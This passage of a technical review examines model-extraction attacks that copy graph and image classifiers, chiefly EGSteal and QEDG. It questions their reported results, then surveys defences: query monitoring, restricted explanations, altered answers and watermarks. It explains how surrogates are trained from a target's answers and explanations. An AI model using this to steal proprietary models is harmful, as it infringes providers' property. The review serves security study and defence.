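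With GCN targets, at least one other method matched or beat EGSteal's fidelity on each of the four collections. On Mutagenicity, GNNStealing had higher fidelity (93.7% against 92.1%) and higher AUC (82.9% against 81.6%). EfficientGNN, which augments graphs without using explanations, beat EGSteal by 0.8 points on AIDS, and MRME tied with it on NCI1. On NCI109, the paper marks MEA-GNN, an early method for copying graph networks, as the best at 88.4%.

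The choice of explanation method mattered just as much. EGSteal ranks atoms inside the surrogate with Graph-CAM, and in the main experiments the target's explanations came from Graph-CAM as well. Ma and colleagues repeated the experiments with four other methods on the target's side, again with these gains in fidelity over the baseline, in points:

| Target's explanations | NCI1 | NCI109 | AIDS | Mutagenicity |
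|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graph-CAM | 11.6 | 11.6 | 5.6 | 8.1 |
| Grad-CAM | 10.3 | 11.0 | 4.5 | 1.1 |
| Gradients | 2.0 | 4.1 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| GNNExplainer | 2.3 | 3.4 | −1.2 | 1.7 |
| PGExplainer | 2.1 | 3.6 | −1.6 | 1.9 |

Many of the smaller gains are within the variation between runs. On AIDS, surrogates trained with explanations from PGExplainer did worse than the baseline on both fidelity and AUC, even though they had more information from the target. A closer match between rankings also didn't always mean a closer match between answers. On NCI109, PGExplainer had a higher tau than Graph-CAM (0.64 compared with 0.36) but lower fidelity (78.0% compared with 86.0%). The 11.6-point gain therefore may not apply to explanations in general.

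### Figures that need care

For HIV, Tox21 and BACE, Ma and colleagues used larger target models pretrained on other molecules. On HIV, EGSteal's fidelity was 95.5%, below GNNStealing's 97.6%. But GNNStealing's standard deviation was 0.00, which suggests that its surrogate predicted the same class for every molecule. If the target labels 97.6% of the test molecules inactive, a surrogate that labels all of them inactive has 97.6% fidelity in every run. EGSteal had the higher AUC, 66.0% against 60.3%, although both were far below the target's 78.9%. Tox21 shows a similar pattern, with GNNStealing at 89.4% fidelity and a standard deviation of 0.03, and EGSteal at 88.5%.

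On BACE, the baseline's fidelity was only 28.7%, although random guessing would agree with a two-class target about half the time. Either this surrogate put most molecules in the class that the target rarely chose, or the figure is wrong. EGSteal's fidelity of 64.9% was far above the baseline's but only 2.5 points above MRME's 62.4%, and EGSteal's standard deviation was 8.6 points.

Some baseline results are nearly identical across target models. On AIDS, DET has an AUC of 85.49%, a fidelity of 83.95% and a tau of 0.13 for the GIN, GCN and GAT targets, and the only difference is 0.01 in one standard deviation. On NCI1, MEA-GNN's results for the GIN and GAT targets are also almost the same, with an AUC of 72.29% and a fidelity of 78.71% in both. Fidelity measures agreement with a particular target, so separate experiments are unlikely to give the same mean and standard deviation to two decimal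 places. The most likely explanation is that someone copied rows from one table to another.

This doesn't affect the comparison with the plain baseline, and in one case it may make EGSteal look worse than it should. With a GCN target on AIDS, DET has the highest AUC of any surrogate at 85.5%, just above EGSteal's 84.5%. If DET's figure belongs to a different target, EGSteal may well have been the best, because the next method reached only 80.2%.

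### What the editing contributed

Ma and colleagues tested the two components by removing each in turn on four datasets. Removing the alignment reduced performance most, while the edited samples mainly improved AUC and fidelity. With both removed, the method is the same as the plain baseline. The paper presents these results in charts without a table of values, so readers can't tell how many of the 11.6 points on NCI1 came from the edited samples.

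The experiments with other explanation methods give rough evidence that editing low-scoring atoms is not very effective with every reasonable ranking. The builder still made edited samples in those runs, using the target's rankings, but editing and alignment together raised fidelity by at most 4.1 points with gradients, GNNExplainer or PGExplainer. However, aligning the surrogate with a different kind of explanation may have done harm that hid some of the benefit of editing.

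The ablation has a more basic limitation. It compares edited samples with no extra samples, which combines several effects. Four comparisons, all with the alignment switched on, would separate them:

| Comparison | What the difference would measure |
|---|---|
| Unedited copies of the queried graphs against no extra samples | The effect of more training steps |
| Random edits against unedited copies | The effect of variety |
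| Edits to low-scoring atoms against random edits | The value of the importance scores |
| New labels against reused labels on the same edited graphs | The damage from wrong labels |

Ma and colleagues report none of these. The nearest substitute for random edits is EfficientGNN, which augments graphs without using explanations. Its fidelity was 1.2 points above the baseline on NCI1, 2.1 above on NCI109, 0.8 above on Mutagenicity and 0.7 below on AIDS. But EfficientGNN also edits graphs differently and has no alignment loss, so we can't tell from comparing it with EGSteal whether the importance scores picked better atoms to edit.

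The ablation supports the claim that some augmentation helps, but without a comparison with random edits, it doesn't support the claim that augmentation helps because the edited atoms were non-decisive. The missing flip rate leaves a similar gap. The researchers could have filled both gaps with little computation, because they had trained the target models themselves and could have labeled each edited graph in a fraction of a second.

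The results for the augmentation setting $\alpha$ also have more than one possible explanation. Values above 0.3, up to the highest tested (0.5), gave lower fidelity than moderate ones, whichever of its two possible meanings $\alpha$ has. The cause could be wrong labels or training on too many unrealistic molecules with correct labels.

### Reused labels in QEDG

QEDG provides a cleaner test. It flips or rotates a stored image and keeps the old label if the surrogate and target agree on the original. Each edited image replaces its original in a training pass, so the edits don't add training steps. Pei and colleagues ran experiments on CIFAR-10 with and without this reuse, using different objectives for the generator. One favours images that are hard for the surrogate to classify (low variance), and the other favours variety within each class (diversity).

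| Generator's added objectives | Accuracy without reuse | Accuracy with reuse | Consistency without reuse | Consistency with reuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low variance | 23.1 | 31.2 | 14.8 | 25.7 |
| Diversity | 40.8 | 41.9 | 36.0 | 37.3 |
| Both | 38.8 | 43.8 | 33.4 | 39.4 |

Reusing labels improved every result, and in the full method it raised accuracy by 5.0 points and consistency by 6.0. The best version without reuse had only the diversity objective, and the full method beat it by a smaller margin, 3.0 points in accuracy and 3.4 in consistency.

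It is hard to explain why the size of the gain varies. It was largest with low variance alone, where, according to Pei and colleagues, the images cluster around the points at which several classes meet. Flipping and rotating might help there by adding variety that the generator doesn't provide. That would also explain the small gain with diversity alone, but not why the gain rose to 5.0 points with both objectives. The paper doesn't report how much the results of this experiment varied between runs. Testing on 10,000 images already leaves each accuracy uncertain by about half a point, and retraining the generator and surrogate could change the results by more. The gain of 1.1 points is therefore weak evidence on its own, but gains in all three settings make it fairly likely that reuse helps.

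"Consistency" here appears to be Cohen's kappa, which corrects agreement for chance:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}.$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of inputs on which the models agree and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance. With ten equally common classes, $p_e$ is 0.1, so a consistency of 39.4 corresponds to a fidelity of about 45%, and 33.4 to about 40%. Kappa would also have shown the problem with the HIV surrogate that apparently predicts only one class, because its observed and chance agreement would both be 97.6%, giving a kappa of zero.

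Even with reuse, QEDG's surrogate disagreed with the target on more than half of the test images after 30,000 queries. In *Attackers Can Do Better*, Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber (2025) got much higher fidelity on CIFAR-10 using images generated with Stable Diffusion and only the targets' hard labels. A surrogate that started from weights trained on ImageNet reached about 66% fidelity with 1,000 queries. A smaller network without those weights reached 54.8% with 20,000 queries to a ResNet-34. The methods don't face the same task, because Stable Diffusion and the ImageNet weights both come from training on real photographs, while QEDG starts without any. For a builder who can use such tools, though, better inputs and starting weights would probably improve the surrogate more than the 3 to 5 points from reusing labels.

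### What an average fidelity hides

*Attackers Can Do Better* tested 180 combinations of surrogate, data and query strategy against three CIFAR-10 classifiers. Its authors also calculated fidelity separately for images that the target classified correctly and images that it got wrong. These results are for surrogates with the target's architecture and 45,000 queries:

| Target | Target's accuracy | Agreement where the target was right | Agreement where the target was wrong |
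|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleNet (a small network) | 91.8% | 94.8% | 43.6% |
| ResNet-34, trained from scratch | 93.6% | 98.4% | 21.1% |
| ResNet-34, pre-trained on ImageNet | 97.1% | 98.2% | 51.4% |

The second surrogate had an overall fidelity of 93.5%, but it reproduced only about a fifth of the target's mistakes. That may be good enough for someone who wants a working classifier, but an auditor using it to find a lender's errors would miss most of them.

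Reusing labels could help or hurt the surrogate's ability to copy the target's mistakes. If the target's answer to a queried input is wrong, the edited samples repeat the mistake and may help the surrogate learn it. But if the mistake depends on details that the builder edits, the target would answer the edited samples differently, and the surrogate learns a mistake that the target doesn't make. Neither Ma and colleagues nor Pei and colleagues report fidelity separately for right and wrong answers, so their experiments don't show which effect is larger.

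The EGSteal experiments suggest an exception to Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber's conclusion that a target's accuracy limits how faithfully a surrogate can copy it. On NCI1, the GCN target had a lower AUC than the GIN target (74.7% against 81.7%), but the plain baseline copied the GCN more faithfully (85.4% against 76.2%). The GCN may have learned a simpler rule, which is easier to imitate along with its mistakes.

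Measured fidelity also depends on the test inputs. One surrogate in *Attackers Can Do Better* agreed with its target on 97.5% of held-out artificial images but on 74.0% of real ones. A builder who tests a surrogate on edited samples could overestimate its fidelity in the same way, even if the target labels each one anew.

### Later studies

Research since EGSteal has mostly tested other attacks. *CITED* (2026), a study of how to protect graph networks, uses GNNStealing as its test attack. *Defending against Model Extraction for GNNs with Model Reprogramming* (2026) covers the classification of whole graphs, but its surrogates learn from labels or probabilities. *GraphIP-Bench* (2026) compares twelve attacks under the same conditions, but not EGSteal. Some of its results vary widely between runs. In one comparison, one attack averaged a score of 67.0 with a spread of 36.5, while another averaged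 96.0 with a spread of 0.4. EGSteal's spreads are mostly much smaller, but its own developers measured them, probably on a single target per dataset.

Other studies change the builder's access. *On Stealing Graph Neural Network Models* (2025) points out that earlier attacks on networks that classify nodes hadn't dealt with severe limits on queries, the setting where edited samples should be most useful. *Dagger* (2026) reports that graph networks are highly vulnerable even to builders with less access than earlier attacks assumed. EGSteal's code is public, so an independent test would not be difficult. Such a test could also supply the comparisons missing from the original experiments by adding random edits and new labels for a few hundred edited molecules.

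## What a model provider can do

A provider never receives the edited samples, because the builder makes them offline after receiving the answers. If a builder queries 1,000 molecules and makes 20 edited versions of each, the surrogate trains on 21,000 graphs, but the provider logs only 1,000. The provider can still restrict the explanations it returns, alter its answers, or mark the model so that it can prove copying later. Ma and colleagues leave defences against EGSteal to future work, and none of the experiments below tested a defence against surrogates trained on edited samples with reused labels. The effects of these defences on such surrogates are therefore inferred here.

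### What query monitoring can see

PRADA, which Juuti and colleagues presented in 2018, looks for unusual distances between one client's queries. For each new query $x_i$, it finds the nearest earlier query that the target $f$ put in the same class:

$$d_{\min}(x_i)=\min_{j<i,\;f(x_j)=f(x_i)}\lVert x_i-x_j\rVert.$$

To save memory, PRADA searches only a stored subset of the earlier queries. Juuti and colleagues expected an ordinary customer's distances to follow roughly a normal distribution. Once PRADA has more than 100 distances, it discards the outliers and calculates the Shapiro–Wilk statistic, which lies between 0 and 1 and falls as the distances depart from a normal distribution. It raises an alarm if the statistic is below a chosen threshold.

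PRADA works well against Jacobian-based augmentation, which creates each new query by moving an old one a fixed step. Changing each of a digit image's 784 pixels by 0.1, on a scale from 0 to 1, moves the image by $0.1\times\sqrt{784}=2.8$. Many queries then have almost the same distance to their nearest neighbour, which creates a spike in the distribution of distances. On MNIST, PRADA detected the attack after 120 queries, 20 queries after it switched from real digits to synthetic ones, and raised no false alarms for simulated customers.

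Edited samples also lie close to their originals, but the target never receives them, so the spike doesn't appear. PRADA can analyze only the original queries, which may look like any customer's. Even an early alarm can come after the builder has learned a lot about the target. In Juuti and colleagues' own attack, 100 real digits were enough to build a surrogate that agreed with the target on 82.9% of test digits.

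A newer detector compares an account's recent queries with the target's training data. Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *D-ADD*, calculate the mean and spread of the network's internal features for each predicted class. With a single feature, their distance between the training data and the queries is

$$(\mu_{\text{train}}-\mu_{\text{query}})^2+(\sigma_{\text{train}}-\sigma_{\text{query}})^2,$$

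where $\mu$ is the mean and $\sigma$ the standard deviation. The detector averages this distance over the classes, giving more weight to classes with more queries. In one test, the target was a CIFAR-10 classifier, ordinary customers sent CIFAR-10 test images, and the attacker sent CIFAR-100 images. The new detector separated the two groups with an AUC of 99.99%, while PRADA's was 41.8%, worse than guessing.

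However, this detector identifies unfamiliar data rather than copying. In EGSteal's main experiments, the builder's molecules came from the same collections as the target's training data, so a similar detector for graphs would probably not flag them. Mei and colleagues argue that someone with enough data of this kind has no need to steal a model, but their molecules may be unlabelled, and labelling each one could take a laboratory test.

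### Restricting the explanation

The 2025 review *Privacy Risks and Preservation Methods in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* reports that explanations reduced the number of queries attackers needed. A provider could therefore return fewer, coarser or noisy scores, or give explanations only to some clients.

Returning coarser scores may do little to prevent editing. In the earlier four-atom example, the scores for "toxic" were 4, 2, −1 and −3. If the provider returned only the signs, the builder could still identify atoms 3 and 4 as the lowest-scoring half. EGSteal's other component trains the surrogate to match the target's ranking. The signs would give it less to learn from there, because they don't show which of two atoms with the same sign scored higher.

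Returning fewer scores has a larger effect. If the provider names only the three most important atoms of a 20-atom molecule, without ranking them, the surrogate can learn from 51 comparisons instead of 190. Editing also becomes less reliable. Suppose the label depends on the top five atoms, and the builder deletes three of the 17 unnamed atoms at random. The deletions miss the fourth and fifth atoms with probability

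$$\binom{15}{3}\Big/\binom{17}{3}\approx 0.67,$$

so a third of the edited molecules lose an atom that matters. With the full ranking, the builder could have avoided all five.

Noise has to be large to disrupt the ranking. If the provider adds normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1 to each score in the four-atom example, atoms 2 and 3 swap places only 1.7% of the time. A standard deviation of 3 raises this to 24%. But a chemist trying to understand the toxicity prediction would then see a negative score for atom 2 about a quarter of the time, even though that atom supports the prediction.

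All these restrictions hurt customers. A loan applicant needs to know what led to a refusal, and an auditor may need the full scores to find out whether the model relies on postcodes. The law can also limit what a provider may withhold. In the United States, Regulation B entitles a refused credit applicant to a statement of the specific, principal reasons, at least on request. A lender can meet this duty by giving applicants their main reasons, and it could return a score for every field only to auditors whose identity it has checked.

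Withholding explanations doesn't fully prevent editing, because the builder can compute importance scores on the surrogate, though these are a weaker guide to the target. EGSteal's gains varied greatly with the explanation method, so a provider would have to test any restriction with the explanation method it offers.

### Altering the answer

Rounding or hiding the probabilities offers little protection, because hard labels are enough to train an accurate surrogate. Changing the labels harms customers. *On Stealing Graph Neural Network Models* tests a defence that flips 10% of the target's predictions at random, which would reduce the accuracy of a two-class model from 90% to 82%. The paper's proposed attack still outperformed the other attacks tested against this defence.

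More recent defences alter answers only when a query looks suspicious. The D-ADD system returns a random label when its detector flags an account's recent queries. For the CIFAR-10 target, this lowered the accuracy of a surrogate trained on CIFAR-100 images from 87.1% to 12.4%, close to the 10% expected from guessing. The target's accuracy on test images stayed at 94.3%. Mei and colleagues say the target lost less than 0.1% in the worst case, but their table shows losses of 0.28 percentage points on MNIST and 0.37 on CIFAR-100.

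Yan Wen, Zhenyi Wang and Heng Huang presented a similar defence for graph networks, GraphRP, in August 2026 in *Defending against Model Extraction for GNNs with Model Reprogramming*. GraphRP first summarises the structure of a queried graph, using properties such as its density, the number of links per node, and the eigenvalues of a matrix that describes its connections. It then measures the squared distance $d$ from this summary to the nearest of five typical summaries of the training data, and calculates

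$$g=\frac{1}{1+e^{-10(d-\tau)}},$$

where $\tau$ is a threshold. The value $g$ controls how strongly GraphRP disturbs the network's internal representations. If $d$ is 0.3 below the threshold, $g$ is about 0.05 and the answer hardly changes. If $d$ is 0.3 above it, $g$ is about 0.95. The disturbance itself comes from training, which rewards accurate answers on familiar graphs and misleading ones on unfamiliar graphs.

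The table gives accuracies on the NCI1 molecules for three surrogate architectures trained on the target's probabilities. MeCo (2023) was the best earlier defence in this comparison.

| Model | No defence | MeCo | GraphRP |
|---|---|---|---|
| GraphSAGE surrogate | 63.5% | 58.6% | 52.1% |
| GIUNET surrogate | 78.7% | 68.3% | 65.6% |
| GIC surrogate | 82.0% | 73.6% | 68.2% |
| Target | 84.5% | 81.1% | 81.6% |

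GraphRP lowered the surrogates' accuracy by 11 to 14 points. It also lowered the target's accuracy by 3.0 points, although the paper describes this loss as less than 2%. The results for attackers who know about the defence are harder to interpret. A GraphSAGE surrogate's accuracy on the MUTAG molecules is 61.5% in one table but 57.3% or less in another, for what appears to be the same attack.

These experiments also differ from EGSteal's in how closely the queries resemble the training data and how many are sent. GraphRP's developers assumed that attackers mostly send graphs unlike the training data. The defence still worked in one test where attackers mixed 10% of the private training data into their queries, with surrogate accuracy on MUTAG rising only from 60.3% to 63.6%. But all the queries in EGSteal's main experiments resemble the training data, so $g$ would probably stay low. Attackers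 in GraphRP's main experiments also sent at least ten queries per training graph, compared with about 0.3 in most of EGSteal's. GraphRP might well flag an edited molecule with a broken ring, but the builder never sends it.

*QUEEN* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) tracks how much of each class an attacker's queries have covered. It measures how close each query's features lie to the centre of the predicted class and adds up the area covered so far. When the total passes a threshold, it changes the returned probabilities so that training on them pushes the surrogate in the wrong direction. Edited samples would extend the surrogate's training data without adding to this total, because *QUEEN* counts only queries.

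If a defence changes an answer, reusing labels could increase the damage. With 1,000 queries, 10% random flips and 20 edited versions per query, the builder would get 100 wrong answers and copy them to 2,000 edited samples. The share of wrong labels would still be 10%, but each mistake would appear on 21 similar inputs, so the surrogate would be more likely to learn it. Editing can also introduce errors. If it had a flip rate of 3% on its own, and the two kinds of error were independent, 12.4% of the reused labels in a two-class problem would be wrong.

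### Proving that a surrogate is a copy

A watermark is a set of unusual answers that a provider trains into a model. For example, the provider might add a small white square to the corner of some digit images and train the model to label them all "3". If a competitor's model also labels these images "3", the provider has evidence that the competitor's model is a copy. *Class-feature Watermark* (2025) describes a procedure in which the provider stores the marked inputs on a trusted platform with a timestamp and later sends them to the suspected model. The claim of copying fails if the same test also finds the watermark in a model that is not a copy.

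Surrogates often don't learn ordinary watermarks, because the builder's queries never trigger them. Jia, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2020), in *Entangled Watermarks as a Defense against Model Extraction*, show this with a model that takes two inputs between 0 and 1 and returns 1 when their sum exceeds 1. As a watermark, the model also returns 1 whenever the second input is −1. A surrogate trained on ordinary inputs learned the main rule almost perfectly, but returned 0 for the watermarked inputs. *Intellectual Property Protection of Hyperdimensional Computing Classifiers* (2026) reports the same failure for classifiers that represent each input as a very long vector, when surrogates were trained on the hard labels of ordinary inputs.

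Jia and colleagues make the target model recognise marked and ordinary inputs by the same internal features, so that a surrogate has difficulty learning to recognise one without the other. On average, surrogates gave the provider's chosen answer for more than 38% of the marked inputs, compared with less than 10% for the earlier method. The target model lost less than 0.81 percentage points of accuracy on average. In *T2S* (2026), the provider instead trains a simulated stolen model, measures how well it reproduces the mark, and adjusts the target model accordingly.

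Edited samples could weaken a mark that was present in the target's original answers, but they can't add one that was missing, since they contain no new information from the target. If the builder treats the corner of a digit image as non-decisive and varies it while keeping the label, the surrogate learns to ignore the corner, including a white square that appears there. An entangled mark might survive better because it shares features with the part of the image that the builder keeps, but the surrogate might still learn to ignore the square itself. *ComMark* (2025) tests its watermark against Jacobian-based augmentation, but that attack gets a new answer from the target for each synthetic input, so the test doesn't show whether a mark survives when edited samples keep their original labels.

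A provider can calculate how much weakening it could tolerate. Suppose an innocent model gives the chosen answer for 10% of marked inputs. In a test with 100 inputs, the provider needs at least 16 matches to keep the chance of a false accusation below 5%. A surrogate that retains 38% of the marks would easily reach that number, but one that retains 15% usually wouldn't. To prepare for this weakening, the provider could also train the simulated stolen model in T2S on edited samples.

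### Measuring exposure

A provider can measure its own exposure by training surrogates with and without edited samples. It should give both groups the same original queries, explanations and number of training steps, and measure fidelity on real inputs that neither the target nor the surrogates have seen. Since it can query its own model freely, it can also label every edited sample to find the flip rate, as long as it keeps those labels out of the training data.

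A provider that tests only a small surrogate could underestimate its exposure. In Juuti and colleagues' experiments on digits, surrogates simpler than the target agreed with it much less often than surrogates with the target's own design, while equally or more complex ones usually did at least as well.

Repeating the comparison at several budgets shows how many queries the editing is worth. The results might look like these invented figures:

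| Queries | Fidelity without edited samples | Fidelity with edited samples |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 74% | 79% |
| 1,000 | 80% | 84% |
| 1,400 | 84% | 86% |

Here, editing is worth 400 queries at a budget of 1,000. A provider that had set a limit of 1,000 queries to keep the surrogate's fidelity at or below 80% would have to lower that limit.

Several training runs are necessary because surrogate fidelity varies by chance between runs. If its standard deviation is 2 points, five runs per group leave a 95% margin of error of about 2.9 points on the difference between groups, so a true gain of 2 points could easily go unnoticed. Twenty runs per group reduce the margin to about 1.3 points.

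The provider can then repeat the test with coarser explanations or altered answers, and compare the drop in fidelity with the loss of usefulness to customers. If the defence alters answers to suspicious queries, the provider should measure fidelity against the answers that ordinary customers receive, because a surrogate that matches the altered answers is not a useful copy. The results apply only to the edits and surrogates that the provider tried, and a more capable builder could reach higher fidelity.
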